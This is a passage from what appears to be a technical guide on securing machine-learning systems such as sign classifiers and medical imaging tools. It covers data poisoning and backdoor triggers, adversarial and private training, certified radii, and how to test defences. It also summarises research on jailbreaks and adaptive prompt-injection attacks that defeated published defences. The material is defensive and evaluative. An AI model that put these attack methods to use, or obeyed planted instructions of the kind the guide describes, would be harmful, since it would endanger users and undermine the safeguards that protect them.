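Filtering means searching the training data for poisoned samples. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a reference set of verified clean samples, equal to at least 10% of the training data, and comparing the rest with it. For 100,000 photographs, someone would have to check 10,000 by hand, which would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the poison this would catch.

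Filters also discard good data. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of the 100,000 photographs, and the filter removes the most unusual 10%. Even if it catches all 100, it also throws away 9,900 genuine photographs, which may include those of the snow-covered and half-hidden signs that the detector most needs to learn. If the attacker's photographs look ordinary, the filter may remove only genuine ones.

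A firm that suspects a backdoor in a pre-trained model can prune the model by removing the neurons that the backdoor seems to use. The firm needs access to the weights to do this, and has to test the model again afterwards.

### Adversarial training

The aim of adversarial training is to make a model give the right answer even for the worst input an attacker could choose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a problem with two nested parts:

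min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. The inner part finds the change that makes the loss largest, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to make that largest loss as small as possible on average (E) over the training data.

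Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. They change the photograph slightly in the direction that increases the loss, move it back to the edge of S if it has left S, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and got very similar final losses every time. This suggests that other gradient-based methods won't find changes that increase the loss much more, though the researchers concede that rare ones could exist.

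With ten steps per photograph, the search makes training take roughly 11 times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network has to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

The most important limit is that the training gives no assurance about changes outside the set S. Researchers usually restrict S to changes too small for a person to notice, which excludes a black sticker. The malware detectors trained on altered pixels had the same problem with altered programs.

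Zhang and colleagues measured how much such protection reduces accuracy. They combined adversarial training with mixing patches from different training images, stopping training early, and distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another. They measured the share of pedestrians the detector missed, averaged over nine levels of false alarms. The defences raised this miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4% without an attack, but cut it from 35.6% to 14.9% under a simple gradient attack on the pixels.

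Whether the defences are worth using depends on how common attacks are. If a missed pedestrian is equally bad whether or not an attack caused it, the defences reduce total misses only when attackers manipulate more than about 7% of the images. A filter for hostile uploads could easily face that many attacks, but a car almost certainly won't, so on these figures it would miss more pedestrians with the defences than without them. However, this comparison covers only the component, and a tracker in the full system may cope better with scattered extra misses than with the long runs of misses that an attack can cause.

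When Zhang and colleagues strengthened adversarial training by doubling the size of the pixel changes, the miss rate at which training settled rose from 16.35% to 23.65%, compared with 11.3% for an undefended model. They also report that adversarially trained models take 15–20% longer to run. This is hard to explain, because the training changes a network's parameters and not the number of calculations. Their protected system took 47 milliseconds per frame instead of 39, and the checks on incoming images, which take 5–8 milliseconds, could account for the whole increase. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 cm in 8 milliseconds.

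### Private training

Developers can use differentially private training to stop a model revealing its training data, which adversarial training does not do. At each training step, they limit how far any one record can move the parameters, then add random noise to hide that record's remaining influence.

In differentially private training, a number called ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance for exceptions. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who studies the model learns little about whether a given patient was in the data. When ε is 50, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, and the formal guarantee is practically worthless. Customers therefore need to know ε to judge the guarantee behind a supplier's claim of private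 training.

The noise added in differentially private training reduces accuracy, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Small datasets lose the most accuracy. A hospital with 500 patients who have a rare disease must hide each person among only 500, so it needs much more noise relative to the useful signal than a firm with 500,000 records. Private training is still worth considering for the hospital, but a carmaker gains little from it if its photographs show only road signs.

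### What a certified radius guarantees

With adversarial training, a developer can say only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Randomised smoothing gives a narrow mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any classifier that works well on noisy images. The method classifies many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added, and uses the most common answer.

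A small change to the photograph shifts all the noisy copies slightly. If a large majority of the copies gave the same answer, a small shift can't overturn it. The size of the change that the majority can withstand is the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

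To compare a change with this radius, one squares the change in each pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1, which already exceeds a radius of 0.64.

Suppose a sticker covers 20 × 20 pixels of the photograph and changes the brightness of each by 0.5. This change has size 0.5 × √400, or 10, which is almost 16 times the certified radius. To stay within the radius, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.032, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A sticker that faint would be almost invisible, whereas the stickers that have fooled sign classifiers were black and white.

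More noise would increase the radius, but not by enough. With the same probabilities, a radius of 10 requires a σ of 7.8, almost eight times the full range from black to white. No sign would be recognisable under so much noise, so the classifier couldn't keep giving the right answer 90% of the time.

The guarantee also applies to the photograph the camera delivers. If the sticker is already on the sign and the classifier reads "speed limit", the certificate only guarantees that small further changes won't alter this wrong answer.

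Some stickers may still fail, but the certificate can't rule out that a given one will succeed. Cohen and colleagues show that a better proof can't extend the same certificate, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes work on other kinds of noise, which certify differently shaped sets of changes.

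 A guarantee that helps against stickers would need a set that allows large changes within a small area.

Smoothing also makes a classifier much less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as they raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1. Later researchers obtained larger radii by adding adversarial training, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Smoothing takes a lot of computing, too. A car that classified 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at ten frames a second would need 10,000 classifications a second.

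### Inputs, queries and decisions

The carmaker has better options outside the model, such as a cross-check against lidar or a map that the attacker can't influence. The extra sensor or map costs money, and the sources will sometimes disagree when nobody is attacking. If one junction in 1,000 has changed since the last map update, a car that passes 20 junctions a day will find a disagreement about every 50 days. The web service has no second sensor, but it can compare each new label with the one from last year's survey of the same road.

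Query limits slow down model extraction because the attacker has to train the imitation gradually, as Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. If a good imitation takes 500,000 answers, a competitor needs 50 days at 10,000 uploads a day and 500 days at 1,000. But the lower limit would also make a highway authority with 40,000 photographs wait 40 days instead of four, and a competitor with ten accounts would still need only 50 days. Query limits don't protect the carmaker against anyone who buys a car and takes the model out of it.

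A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was stolen. The owner adds a secret mark to some training images and gives them deliberately wrong labels. If another firm's model makes the same mistakes on marked images, it is probably a copy. This works best against someone who has stolen the model file, because a substitute trained on the original model's answers to ordinary photographs may never learn the mark.

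The decision rule is the last chance to stop a wrong output. Plausibility limits, such as a maximum height for a sign, take almost no computing, but they don't catch wrong outputs that are plausible. For suspected attacks, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the last verified version of the model ready, along with a "safe mode" model designed to favor security over performance. Service is worse while a fallback is running, and an attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose.

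Human review suits the web service because a person can often spot a sticker that fools a model. Suppose the service handles 10,000 photographs a day and sends the 3% with middling scores to a reviewer. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. An attacker who makes the model confident in its wrong answer avoids the reviewer, so the service should also send the reviewer a random sample of the confident answers.

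### When defences interfere with one another

A firm that faces several attacks will want several defences, but one defence can weaken another. Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built software to test this. They surveyed 35 published defences, a few of which address fairness or explain a model's answers. Eleven had no public code, and others crashed or didn't work with images, so the researchers could connect only 11 of the 35.

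Sharma and colleagues sorted the defences by whether a developer applies them before, during or after training, or once the model is in use. They then used software to test more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier, measuring its accuracy and how well each defence achieved its purpose. To find the cause of a change, the software compared each combination with the same one minus a single defence. The researchers ignored changes below 2% and rated those above 5% as severe.

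Of 15 pairs that earlier researchers had studied, eight conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got noticeably worse. Adversarial training was in five of the eight:

- Adversarial training conflicted with watermarking, fingerprinting (which identifies a stolen model by its natural quirks), pruning against backdoors, a tool for explaining answers, and privacy noise added when the model is in use.
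- Private training conflicted with fingerprinting and with an evasion defence applied after training.
- Watermarking conflicted with pruning.

The last conflict arises because the watermark was itself a backdoor, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a tenth of the training images, and pruning is meant to remove backdoors. The conflict between adversarial training and privacy matters more to a hospital. Sharma and colleagues cite an explanation that adversarial training changes the boundaries between a model's classes in a way that helps attackers infer its training data. A hospital that hardens its scanner against evasion could therefore expose its patients' records.

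Whether two defences conflict can depend on when each is applied. Pruning after adversarial training caused a conflict, but filtering out unusual data before the training improved the results of both defences. When developers also used adversarial training or pruning, filtering the data before adding the watermark worked better than filtering it afterwards, perhaps because the filter wrongly flags watermarked images as poisoned.

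Conflicts between defences are hard to predict. One earlier method used a set of questions to judge whether two defences would conflict, and it wrongly classified adversarial training and pruning as compatible. Its developers found the conflict when they tested the two together.

The share of eight in 15 shouldn't be applied to other systems, because Sharma and colleagues used one dataset of small images, one network, and usually one version of each defence. Their private training had an ε of 50, so stricter privacy might produce different conflicts. Some defences also worked better together than alone, including two evasion defences at different stages and, usually, the four measures that Zhang and colleagues combined. A carmaker should therefore test the exact combination of defences it plans to sell, applied in the same order.

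### Who can apply each mitigation?

The firm that needs a mitigation often can't apply it. The sign classifier comes from a supplier, the carmaker builds it into a product, and a driver or fleet company operates the car. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) distinguish providers of models, of the services that connect them, and of applications, and make each responsible for the controls in what it builds. Application providers planning audits should concentrate on how they integrate the model, check inputs and outputs, and protect users.

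| Part | Attack | Mitigation | Main cost | What it leaves open | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Provenance records, signing, filtering | Staff time, lost data | Poison that looks ordinary | Whoever collects the data |
| Pre-trained model | Backdoor | Signing, pruning | Retesting, lost watermark | Backdoors present at signing or missed by pruning | Supplier signs; anyone with the weights can prune |
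| Training | Evasion | Adversarial training | Computing, accuracy | Changes outside the set S | Whoever trains the model |
| Training | Data leakage | Private training | Accuracy | Evasion, model theft | Whoever trains the model |
| Model in use | Small pixel changes | Randomised smoothing | Accuracy, many runs per input | Stickers | Whoever runs the model, if it tolerates noise |
| Input path | Evasion | Cross-checks | Second source, false disagreements | Attacks on both sources | Product maker |
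| Interface | Extraction | Query limits | Delays for customers | Multiple accounts, models inside sold products | Whoever runs the service |
| Decision rule | Any wrong output | Plausibility limits, fallback | Unnecessary stops | Plausible errors, deliberate triggering | Product maker |
| Decision rule | Any wrong output | Human review | Labour | Confident errors | Operator |

A carmaker that can't retrain the classifier depends on the supplier's evidence. It needs to know where the data came from, which filters the supplier used, and which attacks it tested. If the supplier used adversarial training, the carmaker also needs the perturbation set S. For smoothing, it needs the noise level σ and the certified accuracy, and for private training, it needs the privacy parameter ε. A 2claim that the model is "hardened against adversarial attacks" is not enough, because the supplier may have hardened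 it only against pixel changes.

Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards, a common form for documenting models. None of the nine existing sections is about security. The new one would cover the risks, the sources of the data, the mitigations, the query limits and the results of security tests. The form for datasets would also include a question about known successful attacks. An attacker could read a public card too, so a supplier could publish a summary and give the details to paying customers in confidence. Many developers also don't complete the existing sections. In a study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and under 20% of the cards had the section on risks and limitations filled in.

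The carmaker has to pass information to both its supplier and the car's operators. The supplier can't choose a sensible S unless it knows that the attacker will use stickers rather than altered files. Operators need to know the conditions in which the car can drive itself, what the fallback does and which updates they must install. A highway authority that uses the web service needs to know how many photographs its staff will have to review.

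Operators see the attacks first, so they should report suspicious failures and keep the inputs that caused them. The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to keep logs, security settings and the results of output tests, and to be able to trace each deployed system back to its model version and training data. It also calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. Even a change that looks minor can be significant. For example, if the carmaker prunes or retrains the supplier's classifier, it may undo a defence the supplier had tested, and the supplier's test results no longer apply to the model in the car.

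## Which metrics and tests show that a requirement is met?

A carmaker can judge its supplier's evidence against a requirement only if a test could show that the requirement is unmet. No test could show this for "The model shall be robust", because it specifies neither an attack nor a limit.

A testable requirement states the attack, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the operating conditions, the metric, the threshold and the confidence. The two firms that license the sign classifier could rewrite the sentence like this (the figures are illustrative):

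| Part | Carmaker | Web service |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Printed material on a stop sign | Copying the model by using its answers |
| Knowledge and budget | Knows the detector's parameters; two experts for four weeks | Doesn't know the parameters; ten paid accounts for 90 days |
| Operating conditions | Dry weather, up to 30 mph, four kinds of lighting | Normal service with query limits switched on |
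| Metric | Share of approaches on which the car registers the sign too late to stop | Share of new photographs that the copy labels as the original does |
| Threshold | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 80% |
| Confidence | 95% for each attack and kind of lighting | 95% |

A provider could record these details under the testing headings of the draft standard prEN 18282.

The budget should include the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two methods for making a language model break its rules, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the other had one reply per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success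 in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A method that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

### Linking a metric to a need

The team that trains a model often doesn't know what the finished product needs from it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) offers that team and the product team a shared vocabulary of 30 quality attributes in seven categories. Each attribute is meant to help developers turn a need of the system into a requirement for the component. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 attributes from three international standards and two papers, merged the duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test on the component alone.

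For example, the car must stop at the line, which requires two attributes on the list, functional correctness (the detector must find the sign) and time behaviour (it must do so quickly enough). At ten frames a second, the detector has 100 milliseconds per frame, so a suitable metric for time behaviour is the share of frames that take longer. The carmaker should also measure this share under attack, because the SlowTrack attack made cars crash by delaying their perception.

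Under this vocabulary, a supplier could also meet the requirement "the model shall be robust" without ever testing an attack. Lewis and colleagues define robustness as staying correct under specified faults or conditions, so tests in fog could be enough. They use a different word, resistance, for protection against malicious purposes, but their definition doesn't include anything a tester can measure, so the carmaker still has to specify the attack and the threshold. Their definition of privacy concerns personal information in the component's inputs, which doesn't clearly cover whether a patient's record was in the training data.

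In a survey of 22 practitioners, respondents rated resistance the hardest of 30 attributes to test. When asked what they test or should test, they named accuracy or something similar in about 19% of their answers, and mentioned privacy once. The sample is small and came from organisations the researchers chose, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't expect its model developers to test for attacks unless it asks them to.

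### Which metric for which attack?

The usual metric for evasion is accuracy under attack, the share of manipulated inputs that the model still gets right. It can mislead if the model's accuracy without an attack isn't reported too. For example, an attack might reduce one detector's accuracy from 80% to 76% and another's from 99% to 79%. The second detector is still more accurate under attack, but the attack makes it fail on about 20% of the images it would otherwise have got right, compared with 5% for the first.

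A low attack success rate may also come from the test rather than the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. On office tasks, the attack never succeeded, with or without the defence. The small model used in the test tended to ignore planted instructions when its task was only to read and summarise. Without the undefended run, the defence might have seemed responsible for the success rate of zero. Every test of a mitigation therefore needs a run of the same attack on the same system without the mitigation.

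For backdoor poisoning, testers measure trigger success, the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer, and clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. High clean accuracy is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because attackers design backdoors to leave it intact. It only shows how much a defence reduces accuracy on normal inputs. A larger weakness is that testers can measure trigger success only for triggers they know. A carmaker that buys a pre-trained model can try a patch in the corner of each image and find nothing, but the real trigger may be a yellow square in the middle. A more useful test is to plant several known triggers in the training data, run the whole training pipeline with its filters, and see how many still work.

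A tester can measure training-data leakage with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training set. The overall accuracy of the guesses can hide serious harm. Suppose an attack on a hospital's model identifies 5 of the 500 patients in the training set with certainty but guesses at random for everyone else. On those 500 patients and 500 outsiders, it would be right about 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance, even though five people's diagnoses are no longer private.

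A better metric is the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly identifies as members), such as 0.1%. The attack on the hospital would score at least 1%, ten times what guessing achieves. This metric requires testing on many outsiders. With only 500, a single false positive makes the false-positive rate 0.2%, so the test can't establish a rate of 0.1%.

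For model extraction, the metric is the number of queries an attacker needs to build a copy of a given quality. A test gives only an upper limit on this number, since a more skilled attacker may need fewer. The measure of quality also matters, because if most uploads show the ten most common signs, a copy can agree with the original on 80% of photographs without recognising any rare signs. An attacker might also reach 75% agreement by training on public photographs without sending any queries, so the test should measure how much the web service's answers improve the copy.

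For the whole system, the metric is the harm rate, such as the share of attacked approaches on which the car runs the stop sign. This metric can favour a car that is too cautious. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test or research automated driving. One practitioner noted that a car can have few collisions in a test because it often brakes hard, but this may cause rear-end collisions on a real road. The harm rate should therefore include harm caused by the defence. Another respondent said that a system-level test makes it hard to find which part went wrong, so engineers still need the component metrics.

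Someone or something also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. It is easy to see whether a car stopped, but researchers often use another AI model to judge a language model's replies. If the judge recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly reports a share F of the failures as successes, then a true success rate a will appear as

T × a + F × (1 − a)

Suppose the requirement is an attack success rate below 1%, and the true rate is 1.4%. If the judge detects 70% of successful attacks and has no false positives, the measured rate will average 0.98%, so an unsafe system may pass. If the judge instead labels 2% of failed attacks as successful, even a system that resists every attack will probably fail the test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems but produces success rates of 46% and 60%, because it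 makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Testers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, separately for each system.

### What can a small test show?

Suppose an attack fails in all n trials of a test. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

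p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in n trials, 3 divided by n is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on the success rate, provided n is more than about 30. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs 473 trials instead of 299 to establish a bound of 1%. The test plan has to fix the number of trials and permitted successes in advance. A system with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, so a supplier that could repeat the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

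In the trials on commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and sign failed all three times, but the true success rate of any one of them could still be as high as 63%. Pooling their 84 failures would lower this bound to 3.5%, but only if all the combinations had the same success rate. They clearly didn't, because the other two worked every time.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester films ten approaches and takes 30 frames from each, he has 300 images but only ten independent trials, so the bound on missed approaches is 26%, not 1%. Repeating a test on the same cases has a similar problem. Narisetty and colleagues ran their whole study three times, and the average success rate of one attack varied by only 0.04 percentage points. This shows that the result is repeatable on the eight user tasks they chose for each application, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

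Measured success rates over repeated attempts can differ greatly from those the formula gives. According to figures from Anthropic, an adaptive attacker defeated one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5, in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and over 99% with 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some cases are much harder to attack than others. So a firm has to test the number of attempts its threat model allows, rather than calculate the rate from tests of single attempts.

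Most importantly, the bound covers only the attack in the test. Suppose a tester tries 20 stickers, and one always works while the other 19 never do. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who finds that sticker will succeed every time. A requirement should therefore limit the success rate of the worst attack found, under the worst permitted conditions, not the average.

More trials of the same attack don't solve this problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter in ordinary application code, which checked a model's replies before the user saw them, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. If these had been independent trials of a fixed attack, the bound would be 0.02%. But they all came from one automated attacker, and another might disguise a secret in a way this one never tried. A certified radius covers every change up to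 a given size, but the stickers that matter are far larger than that.

### Testing with an attacker who adapts

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually published before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works, sees the result of each attempt and changes the attack accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a language model break its own rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist prompt injection had an attack success rate of 2% on a static test and 96% on the adaptive one.

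Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers and more than 500 people in an online competition. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the people together succeeded every time. An automated test alone could have made these defences look safer than they were. They also point out that defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference have repeatedly looked strong until someone tried a better attack, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

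A firm can't use these results to predict how often its own attackers will succeed. The researchers gave themselves large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing that would take. They also tested each defence alone, while a product may have several. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. If a requirement sets a limited budget, the firm has to repeat the test within that budget.

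Later work mostly supports the main point of the 2025 study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small language model, including three of the 12 from that study. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on static tests. This is lower than in the 2025 study, but the model and the attackers were different.

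Narisetty and colleagues offer a partial reply by testing Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. The 12 defences instead relied on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, designed to deceive Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time, but an attacker can still use the standard one, so the worst case can't be better than 4.2%. On messaging tasks, the success rate was 10.8%. The researchers admit that their adaptive attack may have been weak. They work for a company that develops security tools of this kind, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

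By late 2026, some models had begun to do well against human attackers too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger automated attacker and tested it on 100 scenarios. Every model they attacked was much less resistant when the attacker was more capable. They switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so the Gemini results apply to the models alone and not to Google's products.

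A firm can't easily repeat such tests on its own model. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse, and the one reproducible open-source attacker they found had little success even against older models. A test report should therefore say who or what attacked the system, when, and how much time they had. A supplier that reports a 0% attack success rate without these details may have used a weak attacker.

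Adaptive testing has no natural end, because a tester who has failed for four weeks might succeed in the fifth. It also costs much more than static testing, and earlier evidence suggests that many real attackers only use simple tricks. It is therefore sensible to stop when testers have used up the budget set in the threat model. Static tests remain useful because they are cheap enough to run on every new version. They can reveal that a system is vulnerable to an old attack, but passing them doesn't show how it would cope with a new one.

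### Where to run the test

The carmaker's requirement covers four kinds of lighting. If it also covers five attacks, there are 20 combinations to test, and each needs 2,995 approaches without a failure. That makes 59,900 approaches, or about 2,000 hours of driving at two minutes each. Simulating them on 100 computers, at ten seconds per approach, would take less than two hours.

| Test | What is real | Cost of one more trial | What it can miss |
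|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model | Almost nothing | Tracker, brakes, driver |
| Simulation | The model and driving software | Some computing time | Real light, camera noise, road surface |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the car's computer or other electronics | Time on laboratory equipment | Most effects of weather and road |
| Field trial | The whole car and the printed sign | A car, a track and staff | Rare conditions, most possible attacks |

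Many component tests are open-loop, which means that the model's output doesn't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test it does, so if a car's detector misses a sign, the car keeps moving and the next image shows the sign from closer up. A carmaker needs closed-loop tests to find out whether a perception error leads to a crash.

In the survey by Liao and colleagues, about 53% of industry practitioners focused on real-world tests, while 62% of academic researchers used simulators, probably because of cost and safety. In about half of the follow-up answers, participants said that simulation may fail to capture real conditions such as changes in light and sensor noise. A sticker attack depends on these conditions, so a simulator that gets them wrong may overstate or understate its effect.

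The MetAdv platform (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets testers run attacks in a simulator, on a driving cockpit in the laboratory, and on real vehicles that carry out the simulator's commands. It also records how often a human driver takes over, which is a useful system-level measure, though a nervous driver will take over sooner. The short paper doesn't report whether the same attack succeeds equally often in each environment. A carmaker would need to know this before relying on the cheaper ones.

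A few field trials can show that a simulator is wrong. If it predicts that a sticker will work on 90% of approaches, and the prediction is correct, the sticker has only a 0.1% chance of failing three times in a row on the track. But three trials can't confirm a low rate. If the simulator predicts that the sticker will work on 1 in 1,000 approaches and it fails three times, the true rate could still be 20%, because three failures would then happen about half the time. The carmaker should therefore use simulation to search for the worst stickers and lighting, and use its limited track time to check them. It can't claim to have shown a rate of 1 in 1,000 on the road without driving thousands of approaches, so it should say how much of its evidence comes from the simulator.

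### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system in one use. These changes can make it invalid:

- Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the firm has to repeat the tests for evasion and backdoors even if ordinary accuracy stays the same.
- New data may contain poison or the records of people who weren't in the earlier set. The firm should check where the data came from and, if the records are personal, repeat the leakage test.
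- A new sensor changes the images that the model receives. A camera that recognises signs from 35 m instead of 45 m also leaves fewer frames before the car must brake, so the carmaker has to recalculate the detector's requirement before testing it.
- A new use can change every part of the requirement. If the carmaker puts the same detector in a heavy lorry, the vehicle needs a longer distance to stop, and a failure may do more damage.

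A change outside the model can matter just as much. If engineers make the tracker stricter, as in the braking example, a detector that passed before may now fail. The firm should also test again when somebody publishes a relevant new attack or attackers get better tools.

The quality model includes attributes for some of these changes, but they don't replace a security test. For example, Lewis and colleagues define retrainability as the ability to produce a new version of a model by the same process on new data. A model can meet that definition and still have a new backdoor after retraining. The practitioners in their survey rated domain adaptability, a model's ability to work in a related field, among the five least important attributes. A developer who agrees with them may not think to repeat the security tests when a customer finds a new use for the model.

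A firm that retrains every month can't spend four weeks on adaptive testing each time. It can run its collection of known attacks on every version and block the release if any of them exceeds the threshold. It can repeat the adaptive test at fixed intervals and whenever it changes the model's architecture, the defence, the sensor or the use. Between those tests, the firm has evidence only that known attacks still fail, and the people who approve each release should know this.

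## What must AI in medical devices withstand?

Suppose a hospital uses AI to check emergency head CT scans. If the tool finds signs of a brain bleed, it moves the scan to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so the tool affects only how long each patient waits. But a patient with a bleed may die or suffer lasting damage if nobody looks at the scan for two hours.

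An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient has to succeed only once. One error would hardly change the tool's average accuracy across the hospital, so that average wouldn't reveal the attack. A doctor may catch the error, or may trust the tool and repeat it.

Medical images and records also come from many sources, including different makes of scanner and other hospitals. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, warns that a model can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic instead of the disease. In one of its examples, photographs of melanoma contain a ruler, which a model could learn to treat as a sign of the disease. The FDA says that testing at three or more clinical sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. This precaution is meant to guard against accidental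 flaws, but it also matters for security, because an attacker who discovers that a model relies on rulers can add or remove one.

### What is law and what is advice?

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and it must release patches, doing so as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm, the FDA can put an application on hold if this information is missing.

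These duties suit ordinary software better than models. A list of software components would include the library that opens the scans, but it wouldn't have to include the fact that 3,000 of the training scans came from a hospital whose archive attackers had broken into.

| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Law | Vulnerability plan, patches, list of software components |
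| Quality management rules, 21 CFR Part 820 | Law | How the company designs, checks and corrects its devices |
| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final advice | Security design and what to submit to the FDA |
| Change control guidance, August 2025 | Final advice | Planned changes to AI models |
| AI device guidance, January 2025 | Draft advice | Data, testing, monitoring and AI-specific risks |
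| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary report | Security threats specific to machine learning |

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that its recommendations are not binding. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the February edition as a minor update to match the new quality management rules.

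The FDA still labels the AI guidance a draft and "not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In practice, law and advice are harder to separate. The FDA intends the draft's cybersecurity section to help companies meet their duties under section 524B, so a reviewer may well ask about the risks it lists. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's questions about topics like data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. This is a law firm's impression of its clients' applications, not a count, but it suggests that companies shouldn't wait for the final version.

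*Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), known as CR515, was published by AAMI, an association that writes standards for medical technology. It covers threats at each stage from data collection to maintenance, but leaves out security risks common to all medical devices. The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in February 2026, and Arnett expects hospitals to ask suppliers about it when they buy equipment. Following it remains voluntary, but companies can use it to look for threats they have overlooked.

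### Seven risks and two minimum tests

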